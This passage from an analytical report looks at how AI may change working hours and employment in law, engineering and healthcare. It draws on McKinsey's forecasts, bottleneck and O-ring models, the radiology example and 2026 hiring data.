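Other bodies have also kept responsibility with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot replace professional judgement, according to PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI*. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent engineers a national position statement on responsible AI use, but the state had not made it law (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident" use of AI.

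ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on the views of engineering firms, public clients, insurers and lawyers. The report concludes that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI, according to HPAC's *ACEC Research* (2026). Such studies explain why firms keep checking AI output, but the views of firms and insurers don't measure how many hours the checking takes.

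Because a licensed engineer must remain in responsible charge of the work, AI can reduce the total hours a design takes and still lower the number of designs a firm can complete. Suppose a design takes an unlicensed junior 30 hours and a licensed engineer 10. AI cuts the junior's time to 10 hours, but the licensed engineer now spends 15 hours supervising and checking. The total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 38 percent. But each design takes 50 percent more of the licensed engineer's time, so a firm short of licensed engineers can complete a third fewer designs. For firms that already turn away work for lack of staff, AI that makes designs easier to check could be worth more than AI that produces them faster.

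Many mechanical and electrical engineers design products for manufacturers and never need to seal a drawing. How much checking their work gets depends more on the company's own tests, product safety rules and the cost of a recall.

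## McKinsey's forecasts: hours that could be automated and hours that will be

Saving time on a task replaces human work only if employers adopt the technology and then need less work from people. The McKinsey Global Institute, which has tried to forecast both steps, currently estimates that automation could take over more than half of US work hours by 2035 but would reduce the human work that employers need by only 21 percent.

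### From 57 percent to 27 percent

In November 2025 McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours. It used official employment and pay figures for about 800 occupations, along with O*NET's list of work activities that occupations share. For each activity, it compared the level of ability the work requires with the level technology has reached, even if only in a laboratory. All the activities require thinking, and some also require physical, social or emotional abilities.

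Software accounts for 44 of the 57 percentage points and robots for the other 13. Software could do about two thirds of the hours of non-physical work, and robots could do more than a third of the hours of physical work. Even the 44 percent is too broad to be an estimate for language models, because McKinsey counts any software that automates non-physical work, with or without AI. The 57 percent is the lower of two scenarios based on experts' estimates, and the higher is 65 percent.

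McKinsey then modelled how quickly employers will adopt the technology. The model allows for the time it takes to install systems, the cost of technology compared with wages, and obstacles such as labour law, a lack of skills and reluctant customers. In the middle scenario, employers automate 27 percent of current hours by 2030, a little under half of the technical potential.

McKinsey values those hours at $2.9 trillion a year. It credits $1.4 trillion to recent advances in generative AI and the rest to older capabilities. If the hours divide in the same way as the money, generative AI contributes

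27 × (1.4 ÷ 2.9) = 13

or 13 points of the 27.

The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how fast adoption is assumed to be. In the middle scenario, machines would do about 28 percent of quality assurance work, and in a faster one about half. McKinsey (2024) had forecast that automation would reach 30 percent of US hours by 2030. The newer middle-scenario figure is slightly lower, although models improved a great deal between the two forecasts.

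McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it a reason to prefer high estimates of what AI can do. The institute accepts no commissions for its research, but McKinsey's partners pay for all of it. Its main recommendation is that companies redesign whole workflows, which is also a service consultants charge for. There is some support for this recommendation, since nearly 90 percent of companies have invested in AI and fewer than 40 percent report measurable gains.

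### Law, engineering and healthcare

The 2030 forecast varies by sector. The middle scenario gives these figures:

| Sector | Hours automated by 2030 | Share of the value that comes from software |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 29% | 90% |
| Healthcare and social assistance | 20% | 77% |
| Manufacturing | 31% | 68% |
| Whole economy | 27% | 77% |

Law firms and engineering consultancies belong to the first sector, and many mechanical and electrical engineers work in manufacturing. These figures are averages for everyone in a sector, including receptionists and machine operators, so they are only a rough guide to the professions.

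McKinsey also sorts occupations by whether people or machines could do most of the work with existing technology. It puts lawyers and software developers in a group where software could do most of the work. Engineers are in a group where people would do most of the work with software's help. Registered nurses are in a group where people would still do most of the work, largely because about half of the hours in those occupations involve physical activity that machines can't yet reproduce. McKinsey doesn't name doctors among its examples for that group, and psychiatrists do much less physical work than surgeons.

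This order matches Goldman's, with law the most exposed and healthcare the least. But in McKinsey's more recent forecast, AI is more likely to help people in law and management do their jobs than to replace them (Estrada, 2026, *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*). Both can be true, because software may be able to do most of a lawyer's tasks while the firm still wants a lawyer to exercise judgement and take responsibility.

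### From half of all hours to a fifth

The forecast for 2035 comes from *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which McKinsey published in September. McKinsey calls automated hours "displaced" if the employer then needs less labour, and "augmented" if higher productivity or new activities absorb the freed time, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026).

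Between 36 and 41 percent of automated hours would be displaced, depending on the racial group of the workers, according to Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*. The groups differ because they tend to hold different jobs. Taking 38 percent as a rough average, the forecasts fit together if automation takes over about 55 percent of hours:

0.55 × 0.38 = 0.21

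McKinsey expects AI to displace mostly tasks that are standardised, easy to check and low-stakes, such as answering a routine billing question rather than adjusting a patient's dose of medicine. By this test, drafting a standard confidentiality agreement is easier to displace than advising on whether to settle a lawsuit, and redrawing an old plan is easier than choosing a building's foundation.

The displaced share probably matters more for professionals than the automated share. If automation takes over half of a profession's hours and 38 percent of those hours are displaced, employers need 19 percent less of the profession's work. If 20 percent are displaced, they need 10 percent less.

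Ramírez and colleagues convert the fall in labour demand into the equivalent of about 36 million jobs. They expect growth elsewhere to create more than 40 million jobs, mostly in healthcare, construction and management, and about 11 million people to change occupation. The new jobs don't offset losses within a particular profession, since a new hospital job doesn't help a junior lawyer whose work has disappeared. Ramírez and colleagues caution that these figures are model results based on a set of assumptions, not measurements.

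### Tasks that hold up the rest

One reason hours can survive automation is that the remaining tasks limit how much a worker can finish. If AI does 60 percent of a job instantly and the other 40 percent takes as long as before, output per hour can rise at most 2.5-fold. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, output per hour is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI can speed up tasks that take 60 percent of working time, doubling the speed of those tasks raises output 1.4-fold, and making them ten times faster raises it 2.2-fold. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise output only 2.5-fold, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

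The remaining work also becomes more valuable. For example, a case might need six hours of drafting and four of negotiation. Before AI, a lawyer who loses an hour completes a tenth of a case less. Once the drafting is instant, losing an hour means completing a quarter of a case less.

In many jobs, the work is also worth little unless every part is done well. Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Economists call this an O-ring process, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time doing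 the others better.

The table applies this reasoning to an invented job. A worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Without a machine, two hours on each task gives the job a value of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

| Tasks given to the machine | Hours on each remaining task | Value if machine quality is 1.5 | Value if it is 3 | Value if it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
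| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 28 | 57 | 171 |
| 2 | 4 | **36** | 144 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | **216** | 5,832 |
| 4 | None | 5 | 81 | **6,561** |

A machine of quality 3 does all four tasks better than the worker did at the start, so the whole job would count as exposed under a task-by-task rating. But the job is worth most if the worker keeps one task and spends the whole day on it. A machine of quality 9 does that task better than the worker can even with the whole day to spend on it, so the worker no longer adds anything.

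The example ignores wages, but a firm might accept lower quality to save a salary. It also assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which probably exaggerates the protection, because a contract rarely becomes four times better when a lawyer spends eight hours on it instead of two.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another like this, and that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They also find that employers may need to automate several tasks together, even if the technology improves smoothly. Hours could therefore hold steady for years and then drop suddenly.

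The time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Suppose AI can do three of a job's six one-hour steps, so that half of the job is exposed, and each handover to the AI and back takes a person 20 minutes. If the three steps come one after another, the person needs only one handover and saves 2 hours 40 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, the person needs three handovers and saves 2 hours.

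### Cheaper services, more customers

AI can also save time on each case without reducing total hours if lower prices bring in more cases. Suppose people in a town have 100 legal problems a year and take 25 of them to a lawyer, who spends four hours on each. AI halves the time per case, and the lawyer halves the fee. If the number of cases doubles to 50, the lawyer still works 100 hours, as before. If it rises only to 35, the lawyer works 70 hours, and AI has replaced 30 percent of the original hours.

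Law has room for this kind of growth because many civil legal needs go unmet. But clients would have to be charged less first, and large firms' hourly rates have been rising. Some people couldn't afford a lawyer even at half today's price.

Radiology is the usual example of a profession that grew despite AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes a persistent shortage of radiologists since then, with backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 FDA-cleared AI imaging products.

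According to McKinsey, the number of American radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, or roughly 23 percent in total. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models.

The case is good evidence that a machine can learn to read scans without replacing radiologists, who also compare scans with patients' histories, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign reports. It is weaker evidence that AI increased demand for scans, because an ageing population needs more of them anyway. AI may also have replaced some of radiologists' hours even though the total grew. If it saved 10 percent of the time on each scan while total hours grew by 23 percent, the number of scans must have grown by 37 percent (1.23 ÷ 0.90 = 1.37). In that case, hospitals would have needed more radiologists without AI.

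People also cite radiology because the prediction failed so visibly, so it is a poor sample of what happens to professions in general. Ramírez and colleagues give a more mixed example. After electronic spreadsheets arrived in the late 1970s, clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained. The software had taken over the clerks' main task. In a law firm, paralegals and the most junior lawyers may be closer to the clerks' position than partners are.

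### Cost and habit

Employers often take decades to make full use of a technology. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, according to McKinsey. Cloud computing, which lets companies run software on rented remote computers, became widely available in the mid-2000s, but in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software that way.

Cost causes part of the delay. Suppose an engineering firm must pay $200,000 to connect an AI system to its design files, and the system saves each engineer 100 hours a year, worth $60 an hour. A firm with 100 engineers recovers the cost in four months. A firm with ten engineers needs more than three years. A better system will surely exist by then, so the smaller firm may sensibly wait. The professional rules on legal practice, prescribing and sealing designs slow adoption further.

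People have nevertheless taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to research cited by Chicago Booth Review, so 30 years seems a poor guide to how soon professionals will try it. Fast uptake is weaker evidence of how soon their firms will reorganise work around it. A lawyer can open a chatbot on the day it comes out, but changing who drafts, checks and bills requires agreement from partners, insurers and clients.

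### If AI can do the remaining tasks too

All these arguments assume that people keep some work that AI can't do. Accountants kept work after the spreadsheet arrived because it could calculate a forecast but couldn't explain it to a client, whereas a language model can do both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. Amodei's company sells AI, and earlier predictions of mass unemployment failed, but neither fact shows that his prediction is wrong.

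Under the bottleneck formula, output per hour can rise tenfold if AI does 90 percent of a job instantly, and twentyfold if it does 95 percent. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises output far more than automating the first few. Even a large increase in demand might not keep up, since a twentyfold rise in output per lawyer would require 20 times as much legal work to keep everyone employed.

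Bottlenecks are also attractive to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical model of the economy, machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. If tasks depend strongly on one another, investment flows towards those with the least data, because they hold up all the others. Automation then never retreats, and the share of income going to the owners of machines grows. In this model, the high value of the remaining human work gives employers a reason to automate it, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's account that value protects workers as long as automation is partial.

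Physical tasks may hold out longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a condition under which an essential physical task always keeps some human workers, even with very capable AI:

(computing power needed to replace an hour of human work) × (hours of human work) > (all the computing power available)

If replacing an hour of surgery took 1,000 units of computing power and patients needed a million hours, full automation would take a billion units. If only 500 million were available, surgeons would still do at least half of the work. But better algorithms and robots would reduce the units needed per hour, and at 400 there would be enough computing power to automate all of it. The argument doesn't apply to reading and writing, which current models already do with modest computing power.

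Estimates based on present abilities also go out of date quickly. McKinsey published its 57 percent estimate in November 2025, before GDPval scores rose sharply. It also assumed that AI mostly couldn't do work that draws on social and emotional skills, which makes up about a third of non-physical hours. The 44 percent estimate for software is therefore probably too low now, although nobody has redone the calculation for law, engineering or medicine. Past growth in a profession's employment doesn't show what will happen to it when AI systems do much more of its work.

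### Employment and hiring in 2026

So far, official forecasts show little sign of mass replacement. McKinsey's figures imply about 5 million more American jobs in 2035 than in 2025, an increase of roughly 3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 3.5 percent. McKinsey builds its model on the bureau's employment data, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The bureau expects employment to grow faster than average in the sectors that contain law firms, engineering consultancies and private healthcare.

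The outlook is worse for some people who work beside professionals. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* reports that official projections showed flat or declining employment for paralegals, legal assistants and computer programmers, partly because of technology such as AI. This fits the spreadsheet example, in which the effect differed sharply between two occupations in the same office.

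Job advertisements are harder to interpret. The share of job postings worldwide that are in professional services, including law and engineering, has gradually fallen since 2019, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). The decline began three years before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started it. The number of professional services postings could also have risen while their share fell, if postings in other industries grew faster.

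The strongest sign of an effect is among young workers. Stanford researchers, cited by Gioino, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in some highly exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The comparison helps rule out a general slowdown, but exposed industries such as technology may also have cut hiring for other reasons. It covers few lawyers or doctors, since most people that age are still training for those professions. Associates at large American law firms were taking on more work in mid-2026, which is evidence against a similar fall there.

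A large fall in junior hiring can have little effect on a profession's total employment. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs, a 19 percent shortfall among them lowers total employment by 1.9 percent, which ordinary growth in demand could offset. But an engineering consultancy that hires too few graduates now may be short of licensed engineers to supervise and seal its designs in the 2030s, unless AI can do that work by then and the law allows it.
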